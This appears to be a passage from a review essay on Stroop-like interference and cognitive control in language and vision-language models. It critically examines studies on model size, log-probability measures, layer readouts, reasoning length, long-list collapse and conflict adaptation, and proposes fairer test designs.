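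Poth and Krause (2025), in *The forced-response method: Urgency rediscovered*, point out that other researchers had already used the method under other names. They also question whether it measures the same thing as an ordinary test. Waiting for a deadline may put people in heightened readiness, with both responses prepared, and this could strengthen the influence of whatever is most conspicuous. Lee and colleagues did find that three well-known influences on ordinary response times also affected accuracy in their task. But they averaged over all processing times, so this finding provides little evidence about the dip itself.

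### Model size in place of time

Wang and colleagues looked for the same curve in vision-language models, using model size instead of response time. They reasoned that a model with more parameters has more computation available, as a person with more time does. They tested 47 models, including open ones with 1 to 110 billion parameters, on 4,410 questions. The questions covered colour words, flankers, labels on objects and several other conflicts, and each had two possible answers. Most tasks also had a "squared" version, which added a second conflict to the first.

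Average accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 85.2 percent for congruent items and 56.7 percent for incongruent ones. On the squared tasks it was 63.4 and 29.7 percent. In the ordinary classic tasks, small models did worse on incongruent items than on congruent ones, while large models did about equally well on both. In the squared tasks, small models were at chance on both kinds of item, while large models scored above chance on congruent items and below it on incongruent ones.

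Wang and colleagues match these results to the human curve. Small models on squared tasks correspond to people in the first 200 milliseconds, who can only guess. Large models on squared tasks correspond to people in the dip, and large models on ordinary tasks to people who have had enough time. The dip is central to their argument because, if accuracy only rose with size, larger models could be better at everything or could have found a shortcut that avoids the conflict. A model that falls below chance must be processing the misleading information, and they take this as evidence of genuine conflict processing.

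The averages for the ordinary tasks are doubtful. The 85.2 percent for congruent items is lower than every congruent score in the appendix, where the lowest is 85.9, so no weighting of those scores could produce it. A simple average of the appendix figures gives 93.7 percent for congruent items and 81.1 for incongruent ones. That is a drop of 12.6 points, less than half the drop in the main text. The main text also reports a drop of 43 to 45 points for flanker tasks, but the appendix lists drops of 1.3 and 3.5. The two sets of figures may cover different models. The main text and appendix agree better on the squared tasks, where the appendix averages are 65.9 and 34.1 percent, so the discrepancy does not affect the below-chance result.

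### What a score below chance can show

A model can score below chance on incongruent items merely because it reads well and does the wrong task. Suppose that a model does the right task on a share q of the items, follows the misleading cue on a share p, and guesses between the two answers on the rest. Following the cue gives the right answer on congruent items and the wrong one on incongruent items, so

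congruent accuracy = q + p + (1 − q − p) / 2

incongruent accuracy = q + (1 − q − p) / 2

Subtracting the second from the first gives p, and adding them gives 1 + q, so the two published averages are enough for a rough estimate of both shares.

| Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Followed the cue (p) | Did the task (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the ink, ordinary | 96.8% | 93.1% | 4% | 90% |
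| Squared Stroop | 59.1% | 36.6% | 23% | −4% |
| Squared flanker, numbers | 57.8% | 34.4% | 23% | −8% |
| Squared, word over an object | 71.9% | 26.5% | 45% | −2% |
| People, flanker, 750 ms | 96.4% | 91.2% | 5% | 88% |

A share cannot be negative, so the small negative values probably mean that q is about zero and that some answers matched neither option. The estimate of q is below 2 percent for seven of the nine squared tasks in the appendix, 7 percent for conflicts about visual properties, and 18 percent for conflicts about background knowledge. These are averages across models, and a few of the largest models may have done better. But on most squared tasks, the models as a group seem to have mostly guessed or followed the misleading cue rather than done what the question asked.

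The human dip by itself would look much the same. The recovery shows that people resolve the conflict, because the same people on the same task go from following the outer arrows to reporting the middle one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even their largest models do not recover this way on the squared tasks. The model curve combines a dip on the squared tasks with a recovery on the ordinary ones, and the two kinds of task may require quite different abilities.

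Size is also an awkward substitute for time because a given model has only one size. Lee and colleagues could follow a group of people from one processing time to the next, but a 7-billion-parameter model does not pass through a 1-billion-parameter stage before it answers. A larger model also uses its extra computation on every item, whether or not there is a conflict. Human interference is the extra time a person needs for items with a conflict, and comparing models of different sizes cannot show whether any one model needs extra computation for those items.

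Size seems to help somewhat, though larger models usually differ from smaller ones in training data and tuning too. In *CogBattery*, models with at least 27 billion parameters gave the word only 8.9 points more often than people did, compared with 33 points for models overall. But LLaVA did no better on the sticky-note photographs with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion.

### Looking inside a single decision

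Four other measures can vary from item to item within one model, as response time does. For each measure, the table gives the result that would count as a slowdown. All four require neutral images as the baseline.

| Measure | What it captures | Result that would count as a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two scores | How close the model came to choosing another label | The ink colour wins by less |
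| Log-probability | How strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one | The preference for the ink colour is weaker |
| Layer-by-layer readout | How far through the network the answer keeps changing | The ink colour takes the lead for good in a later layer |
| Length of written reasoning | How much the model writes before it answers | The model writes more before naming the ink |

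The first two measure how decisive the answer was. One can link this to time with a model of decision-making like the one in Cohen and colleagues' network, where evidence builds up faster when one answer has a larger lead. If the lead is the same at every step, then

number of steps = threshold / lead

Suppose a decision model is added to CLIP, and at each step it adds one answer's lead over the other to a running total until the total reaches a threshold of 0.3. A lead of 0.03 then takes 10 steps, and a lead of 0.01 takes 30. CLIP itself takes no such steps, so any delay calculated this way comes from the decision model and would be a prediction about CLIP, not a measurement.

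For CLIP, the two measures are almost the same, since its scoring rule turns a similarity gap of 0.03 into a difference of 3 in log-probability. Both are hard to use with CLIP because it usually gets the ink color wrong on incongruent images. The few it gets right are presumably the easiest, so comparing only correct answers would make interference look smaller than it is. Including all the images and giving each error a negative lead avoids this, but mixes errors with narrow successes. Either measure would work better for the many generative models that almost always name the ink color correctly. Teker and colleagues suggest looking for Stroop-like slowdowns in the probabilities that generative models assign to tokens, but did not do so themselves.

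### Interference without a wrong answer

In a text-only task, log-probability has already revealed interference that accuracy would miss. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave language models familiar words with temporary new meanings. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The right answer was "forest", and the wrong answer, based on the usual meaning, was "hospital". The neutral version replaced "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", and kept the same two answers.

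The score for each prompt is the lead of the right answer:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

Interference is the average S on the neutral versions minus S on the conflict version. For one 2-billion-parameter model, S averaged 16.64 with neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so interference was 8.61. The odds favoring "forest" over "hospital" fell from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one. Even with "doctor", the model would almost never have answered "hospital", so a test of accuracy would have shown no interference. Similarly, a person doing the Stroop task can name the ink correctly but take longer.

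Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, enough to divide the odds in favour of the right answer by about 4 to 15. Interference also grew with the strength of the usual association, measured by a prompt that redefined nothing. This held for three of the four kinds of redefinition. The exception was opposites, such as defining "small" as "big", which Han-yu Wang considers closest to the Stroop task. Opposites also produced the least interference, though their prompts asked for a synonym while the others asked for a related word.

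The same study helps to show why model size is a poor substitute for response time. Larger models had less interference, but so did models tuned to follow instructions. If the analysis used natural logarithms, this tuning was associated with about the same reduction as a tenfold increase in size.

Han-yu Wang explicitly limits the comparison with Stroop to the design of the experiment, which matches conflict items with neutral ones, and does not assume that redefining a word is like seeing it in the wrong colour. A similar test with images would compare BROWN in red ink with TABLE in red ink, and measure how strongly the model prefers "red" to "brown" in each case. This could detect interference even in models that name every ink colour correctly, but the strength of a model's preference need not vary in the same way as a person's response time.

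### Does the answer settle in a later layer?

A network's layers run in a fixed order, so they are the closest thing to a time course within one pass through a model. Researchers can apply the model's final output step to the activations of each earlier layer to see which answer scores highest at that point. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) suggests that the depth of processing for each token may reflect effort better than the number of tokens does.

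Researchers could plot how strongly each layer of a model favours the ink colour in a Stroop image. If the curve turned towards the word in the middle layers and back to the ink colour in the last ones, it would be the closest counterpart to the human dip and recovery, because it would come from one model answering one question. The model would still take the same time to respond, since the remaining layers run even after the answer has settled. An early layer may also hold information in a form that the final output step cannot decode, so the ink colour could appear late in the plot even if the model computed it early.

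The order may be different in CLIP. Hufe and colleagues found that its information about the printed word builds up later than its information about the object. If word information also builds up later than information about ink colour, stopping CLIP early would reduce interference, whereas making people answer early increases it.

Han-yu Wang also worked layer by layer, using a different method called activation patching. It copies internal activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt and measures how much of the lost lead comes back:

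recovery = (patched lead − conflict lead) / (neutral lead − conflict lead)

Copying activations at three places (the word being defined, its new meaning and the later question) restored between 92 and 106 percent of the lead in five small models. The most effective layer ranged from layer 2 in one model to layer 15 in another. We cannot tell from these numbers when the conflict arises or ends. As the paper notes, copying activations early at the words that differ is nearly the same as swapping the words themselves, which would remove the conflict before it began.

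### Counting the words a model writes

Models that reason in writing before they answer can use more computation on a hard item, because each extra token requires another pass through the network. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* found that the length of this reasoning predicts human response times in four areas of reasoning, both across problems within a task and across tasks. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko's group led the research, which the journal PNAS published in November 2025 and which has drawn several published objections and replies.

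Later results are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested whether the match holds after controlling for problem length, since people take longer to read long problems. For at least one large model, it clearly did. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words, which are closer to Stroop items because people judge them quickly. The model o4-mini wrote more about the words that took people longer to judge, but the results did not support a general match between reasoning length and human effort.

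The finding closest to a Stroop effect is evidence, cited in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), that reasoning models use more tokens on material that goes against common associations than on material that fits them. In the paper's own experiment, on choices between pairs of social media posts, reasoning token counts for OpenAI's o3 came only in multiples of 64, and the analysis left out 19 pairs with a count of zero. A Stroop question might need so little reasoning that this rounding would hide any difference.

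None of these experiments used colour words in conflicting ink. Using them would add another ambiguity, since a model may write more about RED in blue ink than about TABLE in blue ink simply because there is more to describe. A sentence noting that the word and the ink disagree adds tokens even if the model had no difficulty. Counting only the tokens before the model first names the ink would help, as would instructing it not to describe the word.

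Reasoning models also allow a more direct version of the forced-response method. An experimenter could stop a model after 0, 20, 50 or 100 tokens of reasoning and make it choose between the ink colour and the colour the word names. If its accuracy on incongruent images fell below 50 percent at the early stops and recovered at later ones, one model would show both the dip and the recovery on a single task. Repeating the test on neutral images, with the same stopping points, would show whether the extra reasoning was resolving a conflict or just helping the model to name colours.

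## Do Stroop tests show that models have or lack cognitive control?

People taking the Stroop test have to follow an instruction to name the ink colour of a conflicting word despite a stronger habit of reading it, so many psychologists use the test to measure cognitive control. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to models and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In one study, models stopped naming the colours as the list of words grew longer, and the researchers concluded that the models' architecture lacks control. In another, models did better on a conflicting word after another conflicting word, a pattern that many psychologists attribute to control in people. The two studies used different tasks, and psychologists disagree about whether such results reveal control even in people.

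### Long lists of coloured words

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) found that models failed the Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026. In *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Dolan (2026) describes the main tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each image contained one to forty items, and the model had to read the words or name their colours. There were five kinds of list: colour words in matching ink, colour words in conflicting ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of Xs.

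GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both read the words almost perfectly. They also named the colours very well when the word matched the ink colour, however long the list, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. When the words conflicted with the ink colours, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91 percent for five words to 57 percent for ten and 15 percent for forty, according to the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24 percent at forty. When a list mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones dropped to nearly zero.

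Dolan gives lower figures for long lists, with GPT-4o at 1 percent for both twenty and forty words and Claude at 10 percent for forty. These probably come from the mixed lists. But Dolan's five-word figure for GPT-4o is 91 percent, the same as in the release, so the article may combine results from two kinds of list. The drop is very large in both sets of figures.

GPT-4o's percentages work out to about 4.6 colours named correctly in a list of five, 5.7 in a list of ten and 6 in a list of forty. GPT-4o could have named roughly the first six colours and then switched to reading, or it could have got every colour right in a few of the long lists and none in the others. Accuracy at each position in the list would distinguish these explanations. Claude's results don't fit a fixed limit on the number of colours named, because it apparently coped with lists of twenty but got only 24 percent right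 in lists of forty, which is fewer than ten words.

Once a model starts reading the words instead of naming their colours, it could keep doing so. These models write their answers one token at a time, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next. After a model has written a word instead of its colour, its input for the next item includes an example of reading.

The models named the colours of the Xs almost perfectly, so neither poor colour vision nor the number of items explains the failure. But a string of Xs gives a model almost nothing to read, which makes the office words a better comparison. A model that answered "desk" instead of the ink colour would have switched from naming colours to transcribing text, whatever the text meant. In people, this would be called task conflict. If the failure occurred only with colour names, it would suggest informational conflict.

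Patel and colleagues also showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten conflicting words without any instructions. Claude recognised the image as a Stroop test and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. The researchers take this as evidence that recognising the task is not enough to perform it. However, the result comes from a single conversation in which nobody had asked Claude to name the colours.

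### Is the architecture to blame?

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer, the type of network these models use. A transformer's attention mechanism weights each piece of the input to determine how much it contributes to the next step. The instruction to name the ink is just one of those pieces. Patel told Dolan that attention can therefore place only a soft constraint on reading, while a mechanism for executive control, another name for cognitive control, would impose a hard one.

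A made-up calculation illustrates how a soft constraint might weaken as the list grows. Suppose the instruction competes for attention with n words, and its score is higher than each of theirs by s. Attention uses the softmax function, so the instruction receives the weight

weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

With s = 3, the instruction's weight is 0.80 for five words and 0.33 for forty. Forty Xs would lower this weight just as much but would do little harm, because the Xs do not suggest a wrong colour.

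A soft constraint need not be a fixed limit. By the same calculation, if training raised s to 6, the instruction would keep a weight of 0.91 even with forty words. Real transformers also have many attention heads in many layers, and some heads could specialise in tracking the instruction.

Human control seems to be soft too. In the network built by Cohen and colleagues, the task unit strengthens the colour pathway but does not shut off the word pathway. If people could completely block the word, they would show no interference. People do keep to the task on long lists much better than GPT-4o did. Stroop's students left less than 1 percent of their answers wrong on sheets of a hundred words. This large difference in performance does not prove that people have a hard constraint.

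The published abstract also makes a narrower claim than the preprint of March 2025. The preprint describes executive control as "lacking" in the architecture of artificial attention. The later abstract describes transformers as lacking "an explicit architecture" for it and as fundamentally limited in resolving conflict across long contexts. A network can perform a function without a separate part for it, so the lack of an explicit architecture does not by itself imply that transformers are incapable of executive control.

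Patel agrees that training could remove the failure, telling Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task". Patel expects that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but only through skills specific to the task, not general control. The structural claim is therefore hard to refute with Stroop results alone, because even a perfect score could reflect exposure to similar lists. One could test for general control by training a model on long lists of coloured words and then giving it a different conflict, such as misleading labels on objects. If the training also made the model much better at handling the labels, it would have learned more than a skill for one task.

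### Code and written reasoning

Some models can write and run a program to analyse the image. Patel says the models the team studied did this inconsistently, but that those that ran code tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel does not count this as cognitive control and compares it to blurring one's vision to avoid reading the words.

The comparison is fair for a program that measures the colour of the pixels, because it never has to choose between the word and the ink. Patel's view that written reasoning also avoids the task is less convincing. A model that writes "the word is RED, but the ink is blue, so the answer is blue" has identified both and chosen the one it was asked for, which arguably counts as cognitive control. This process might still differ from the one people use when they answer in under a second, so researchers should report results with and without reasoning separately.

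### Newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so the problem affected more than one generation of models. These models are also now more than a year old, and there seem to be no published results on long Stroop lists for models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from simpler or different tests. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 never answered with the printed word when the question was typed and the two colours were clearly different. However, each image in that study contained only one coloured word.

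*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, includes a related test. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Several models from different companies got it wrong. The model has to ignore what the words say, but a wrong answer is not necessarily caused by interference, because the model also has to find the right letters and the words do not have to name conflicting colours.

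Consistency still seems to be a problem in the study's wider results. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success over repeated attempts and four related questions, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. We therefore cannot infer from these results how often models fail at easy visual tasks in general, or whether they would still abandon colour naming halfway down a long list.

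### Conflict monitoring in people

Even a fresh test on the newest models would leave open what the Stroop task measures. An influential theory of control in people, conflict monitoring, comes from Matthew Botvinick and colleagues (2001). They added a monitor to a network like the one built by Cohen and colleagues. The monitor detects when incompatible responses are active at the same time, and it responds by increasing attention to the ink colour. For two competing responses, the amount of conflict is proportional to

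activation of "red" × activation of "blue"

The product of the two responses' activations is 0.09 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 if both are 0.5. Conflict is therefore greatest when both responses are strongly active, and the monitor then strengthens control for the items that follow.

Algom and Chajut point out that the evidence for this theory comes almost entirely from two findings. In the proportion-congruent effect, the Stroop effect is smaller when most items in an experiment are incongruent. In the Gratton effect, people respond faster to an incongruent item after another incongruent item than after a congruent one. According to the theory, both effects occur because recent conflict increases control.

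Algom and Chajut think there are simpler explanations. In an experiment with four words and four inks where 80 percent of the items are congruent, RED appears in red ink four times out of five, so people can predict the ink by reading the word. If only 20 percent are congruent, RED appears in red 20 percent of the time and in each of the other inks about 27 percent of the time, so the word hardly helps. People have good reason to pay more attention to the words in the mostly congruent experiment, whether or not anything in the brain monitors conflict. For the Gratton effect, Algom and Chajut cite James Schmidt, who attributes the evidence for conflict monitoring to biases in learning and memory.

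They also object that small changes in the salience of words and colours can remove or reverse the Stroop effect while the number of incongruent items stays the same, which they consider devastating for the theory. But the amount of conflict in Botvinick's model depends on how active the responses are, not on how many items are incongruent, so a less salient word should activate its response less and create less conflict. The finding shows that salience matters a great deal, but a conflict monitor could also exist.

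Algom and Chajut also argue that control should have been very strong in Stroop's original experiment, because every item was incongruent, yet Stroop found perhaps the largest effect on record. This does not settle the question either, because the theory predicts that the students would have shown even more interference with a smaller share of incongruent items, which Stroop did not test.

A stronger objection is that the theory defines conflict too loosely. In Botvinick's model, even RED in red ink produces a little conflict, and so does an ordinary green apple, although "green" and "apple" can both be true. Later versions also count other sources of competing activity, such as random noise and a bias towards one response. If almost anything can produce conflict, the theory could explain almost any result.

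The results on mixed lists look like a proportion-congruent effect in models. GPT-4o and Claude named the colours of conflicting words less accurately when the list also contained matching words. In people, conflict-monitoring theorists usually take this pattern as a sign that more frequent conflict has strengthened control. Patel and colleagues count a different result from the same experiments as evidence against control. They report in the abstract that the models failed to increase control as interference grew, by which they mean as the lists got longer.

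### Two words in one image

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a version of the Gratton effect in 13 open models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families. Each image contained two colour words, side by side or one above the other. Hu instructed the models to name the two ink colours in order, using exactly two words, and not to read the words. The images used six colours, and the two words in an image had no colour in common, whether as a name or an ink, which gave 630 combinations for each arrangement.

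| First word | Second word | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | Congruent | 30 |
| Congruent | Incongruent | 120 |
| Incongruent | Congruent | 120 |
| Incongruent | Incongruent | 360 |

Hu measured the log-probability that each model assigned to the correct colour of the second word. When that word was incongruent, the log-probability was higher on average after an incongruent first word than after a congruent one in 12 of the 13 models. In InternVL 3.5 4B, the error rate on the second word was 17.5 percent after a congruent word and 2.5 percent after an incongruent one.

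Only the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL showed the reverse pattern. Hu suspects the task was too easy for it, since it named every colour correctly. The 32-billion version also scored 100 percent but still showed the usual pattern, so perfect accuracy alone does not explain the reversal. When a model gives every answer a probability close to 1, though, the remaining differences in log-probability can be tiny and may not mean much.

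Hu's design avoids two problems that complicate the human evidence. No colour from the first word repeats in the second, so repetition cannot make the second word easier. The models also did not learn from one image to the next, so they could not pick up a correlation between words and inks during the test.

But two words in one image differ from two successive trials. In a typical computer-based experiment, people see the second word only after responding to the first. They may carry over a change in attention from the first trial, but they cannot start processing the second word until it appears. Hu's models received both words before giving any answer, so the first word could affect how the network processed the second from the start. The design is closer to Stroop's printed sheets, where people could see all the words at once.

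The first answer can also clarify the instruction. Suppose the model initially assigns 80 percent probability to the rule "name the ink" and 20 percent to "read the word". If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both rules and doesn't help distinguish them. But if the word is RED in blue ink and the model answers "blue", that answer fits only the ink rule. The model can then continue the same way and do better on the second word without any increase in control.

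Hu acknowledges that conflict may help models understand the task. To test this, researchers could add a clear worked example of an incongruent word to the instructions. If the first word in the image then made no difference, it had probably been helping by clarifying the rule. If it still helped, the case that models adjust their control would be stronger.

The same explanation could account for the results of Patel and colleagues. A correct answer to a conflicting word gives the model another example of naming the ink color, while a correct answer to a matching word is consistent with both naming the ink color and reading the word. Mixed lists therefore contain fewer helpful examples. If the model reads a word by mistake, its answer also becomes an example of reading instead of naming the ink color. Early answers could therefore help the model keep naming ink colors in a list of two words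 but cause it to start reading the words in a list of forty.

### Features that respond to conflict

Hu also looked inside InternVL 3.5 4B for what produces this behaviour. Hu used a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that tend to be active together were then grouped into what Hu called supernodes.

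Hu found one supernode for red ink in layers 8 to 11 and another in layers 19 to 33. The supernodes for the word RED were in layers 3 to 15 and 19 to 33, and they shared some features with those for the ink. In the early layers, the word had more features than the ink, which Hu compares to the greater automaticity of reading in people. The comparison is loose, because the ink had more features in the late layers and a count of features doesn't show how strongly they affect the answer.

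A third kind of supernode, in layers 24 and 25, was more active on the second word when the first word had also been incongruent. Hu disabled it by setting its features to zero.

| Items | Errors before | Errors after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruent word after a congruent one | 17.5% | 59.2% | 41.7 points |
| Incongruent word after an incongruent one | 2.5% | 20.8% | 18.3 points |

The supernode clearly helps the model to name the colours of incongruent words. It may deal specifically with conflict, since errors on congruent words hardly changed, but a model can get those right by reading them. Only neutral words would show whether colour naming in general was damaged. After the change, the model also sometimes wrote "ink" instead of the second colour, which looks more like confusion about the instruction than a failure to resist the word. Hu found the features active in many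 different contexts and could not interpret them clearly.

The results also indicate that most of the conflict adaptation, the first word's influence on the second, comes from something other than the supernode. Before Hu disabled the supernode, the model made 15 percentage points more errors after a congruent word than after an incongruent one, and afterwards the gap was 38.4 points. Error rates near zero have little room to fall, so odds give a fairer comparison. Before the change, the odds of an error were about 8.3 times as high after a congruent word as after an incongruent one, and after the change they were still about 5.5 times as high.

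### Different tasks and different conclusions

The argument that control emerges with scale is based on another kind of test. Wang and colleagues compared models of different sizes on single conflicts with two possible answers, and larger models resolved most of the ordinary conflicts. *CogBattery* used text alone, with a written colour label in place of the ink. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) also used text, in a flanker task where models had to respond to one letter in a string and ignore the letters around it.

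| Study | What the model had to do | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Name up to forty colours in one image | Accuracy as the list grows | Collapse on long conflicting lists |
| Hu | Name two colours in one image | Probability of the correct second colour | Better after conflict in 12 of 13 models |
| Wang and colleagues | Resolve one conflict at a time | Accuracy by model size | Larger models do better on ordinary tasks |
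| *CogBattery* | Report a colour label and ignore a colour word | Errors compared with people's | Much smaller gap for the largest models |
| *Strong Memory, Weak Control* | Respond to one letter among others | Accuracy on conflicting strings | About 40 to 60 percent |

These results can all be true. A large model may nearly always resolve a single conflict and still lose track of the task after several in a row. It may also do better after an incongruent word without being able to sustain that improvement through a long list. Patel and colleagues' test depends heavily on maintaining a goal over many answers, which the single-item tests barely require.

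The evidence that control grows with scale is also mixed. In *CogBattery*, conflict in the Stroop task increased models' error rates by 32.0 percentage points more than people's. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was 4.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −3.1 to 14.2. But an analysis across all the models found no reliable relationship between size and interference. There were few large models, and the models differed in more than size.

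The same large models compare differently with people on other tests of control. In a go/no-go task, none of the models responded when it should have held back, whereas people did on 21.4 percent of such trials. On the flanker task, conflict increased the models' errors by 10 points more than it increased people's. A Stroop score is therefore weak evidence of how human a model's control appears in other tasks.

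*CogBattery* tested whether tasks that psychologists group together, such as Stroop, flanker and go/no-go, also belong together in models. It used each model's scores on some tasks to predict its score on another. Scores on tasks from the same group reduced the prediction error by only 3 percent, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well. Stroop scores are therefore weak evidence for a general ability to control responses, though this result does not rule one out.

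Psychologists also have difficulty establishing attentional control as a single measurable ability in people. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* (2025) reanalysed Stroop, flanker and other conflict tasks from three earlier studies, using a model of how decisions unfold over time. It found that the difficulty was not fully explained by noisy measurements or by people trading accuracy for speed. If a person's Stroop score does not reliably represent a general ability, a model's score can hardly show that the model has or lacks one.

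### What a common test would need

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same images and ask for the same answers. The lists should range from one to forty words and include neutral, congruent and incongruent words. Scoring each position separately would show whether a model names the colours correctly at first and then switches to reading the words, or reads them from the start. Every word should appear equally often in every ink, so that reading the word never helps to predict the colour.

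Teker and colleagues found that accuracy on incongruent images depended strongly on the prompt, so poor accuracy with one wording cannot show that a model lacks control. Using several clear wordings, each with a worked example, would make it less likely that conflict improves performance only by clarifying the task. Models should take the test without running code, and researchers should compare models of several sizes from the same family.

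To separate the effects of control and salience, experimenters could adjust the letters and colours until each model identified both equally well when there was no conflict. If this removed the collapse on long lists, Algom and Chajut's explanation would fit the models well, and there would be less reason to attribute the collapse to a lack of cognitive control. If the collapse persisted, the models would more likely be failing to keep to the instruction.

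The effect of earlier answers needs its own test. Experimenters could show the words in separate images, one after another, and replace some of the model's previous answers with correct or incorrect ones. If a few inserted mistakes made the model start reading the words, and a few inserted correct answers made it return to naming colours, then its own earlier answers would be causing much of the effect. People notice their mistakes and recover from them, as Stroop required his students to do. A model that could return to naming colours after several inserted mistakes, without a reminder, would provide better evidence of control than one that never made a mistake.
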